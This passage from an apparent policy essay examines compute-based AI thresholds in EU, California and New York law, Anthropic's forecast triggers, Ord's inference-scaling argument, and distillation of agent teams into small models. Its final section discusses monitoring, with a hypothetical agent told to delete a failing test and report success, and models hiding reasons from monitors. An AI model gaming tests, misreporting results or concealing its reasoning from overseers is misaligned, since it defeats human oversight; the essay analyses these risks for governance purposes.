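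It also shows two weaknesses of forecast triggers. The first is that outsiders can't easily check them. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions. The second is that when a forecast triggers a threshold, the duties attached to it may not apply yet. Anthropic promises outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not seem to have crossed the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. In the amended filing, it then dropped an earlier statement that it had designated none of its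 current models as exceeding the threshold. So Anthropic has met the threshold, but it is unclear whether it has a model to which the review duty applies. A rule that lets forecasts trigger a threshold should also specify which duties begin before the forecast model exists.

### Laws that count training computation

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York. But these laws begin with a different kind of threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

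| Law | Training threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish safety information, with further duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

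By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This total is above the EU's threshold and below those of California and New York. Legislators chose to count training operations because a developer can calculate the number before training begins, when nobody can test what the model can do.

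These laws don't count the compute used to run a finished model, so they treat a team and a single agent on the same model alike, however many more tokens the team uses.

The laws leave out run-time computation, which can have a large effect even when the amount is small. Adding it to the training total would achieve very little, because the total would barely change. Writing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If the 1,000 agents that wrote 2 billion tokens for the second Fermat proof had run on the 400-billion-parameter model, writing those tokens would have taken about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/22,500 of the training total. Even if rereading their contexts had multiplied this by 100, it would still have been under half a percent of the training total.

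Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 30% of the EU threshold. A scaffold equivalent to a 10-fold increase in training compute would make it perform like a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. The size of the gain depends on the task. Some teams of small models have beaten much larger models on research tasks with many tools, but on other tasks a team adds nothing.

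### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025, that governance by training thresholds could be derailed if developers increasingly improve performance through inference, the computation used to run a model. The consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train better models inside the lab. Ord made this general case a year and a half before the essay on teams that *Import AI* quoted.

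If the extra computing power goes to serving customers, Ord also expects that publishing or stealing a model's weights would matter less, presumably because whoever has the weights still needs enough chips to run the model for a long time. He expects the first human-level systems to have less impact, since each would be expensive to run. High running costs therefore give some protection against dangerous agent teams at first. That protection weakens as prices fall, so a regulator who relied on it would need to check regularly how much a dangerous team costs to run.

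Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* agreed that existing oversight had a gap, because a model trained below the EU's training threshold could later gain advanced abilities through heavy use of computation at run time. Ord became more cautious in his October 2025 revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He wrote that rapid growth in inference would only "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models, and he presented damage to training thresholds as only a possibility.

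The more cautious version seems right. Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds only determine which developers have to run tests, which then measure the danger. A company whose best model is above the threshold already has to assess it, and under the EU Code that includes testing with scaffolds, so teams built on the largest models are mostly covered. The EU can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Ord's objection is strongest for teams built on smaller models in places where the law has no such exception.

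He was less sure what would happen if labs used the extra inference for training. He raised the possibility that AI systems would improve themselves through iterated distillation and amplification, the cycle Christiano proposed. This kind of distillation can also put some of a team's ability into a model that stays far below every legal threshold.

AgentArk's figures show that training a single model on a team's debates can take little computation. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 15 trillion tokens starts with about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 7% of the EU threshold. Luo and colleagues' simplest training took six hours on one graphics processor, which adds at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. If each of their 2 million debate transcripts had 2,000 tokens and came from models with 32 billion parameters, writing them would have taken roughly another 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations. Together, the debates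 and the extra training would add less than a thousandth of the computation used in the student's original training.

The three laws treat this extra computation differently, but it adds little to the total. The EU's act counts the generation of synthetic training data, so it would include the debates. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, though an experiment like AgentArk would have cost far less. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

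This gap is not yet very dangerous, because the distilled models learned only part of what their teams could do. The gap would grow if distillation worked better on long projects. A developer might then run an expensive team for months, train a small model on its work and publish the weights, without using anywhere near 10²⁵ operations to train the small model. Tests of the finished model would reveal this only if someone were required to run them.

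Company frameworks already fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with California's act and the EU Code, and it applies legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds, so it could require safeguards for a small distilled model with dangerous abilities even if no law covered the model. A developer without such a policy would have no equivalent duty.

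### Oversight of a model that has absorbed a team

Absorption could make a model harder to oversee even if its score stayed the same. Agents in a team have to write down whatever they pass to each other, so the developer can store the messages and have another model search them for problems. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them, and those logs could easily include messages between agents. If a planner told a programmer to delete a failing test and report success, the log would contain the instruction. A single model could decide to do the same thing without writing down why, especially if its developer had trained it only on final answers or rewarded it only for results. But many single models write out their reasoning, agents can leave their real reasons out of their messages, and no person could read the 2 billion tokens from the second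 Fermat run. A developer who replaces a team with one model should therefore repeat the monitoring tests as well as the capability tests, for instance by planting the same forbidden shortcut in both systems and counting how often the monitor notices it.
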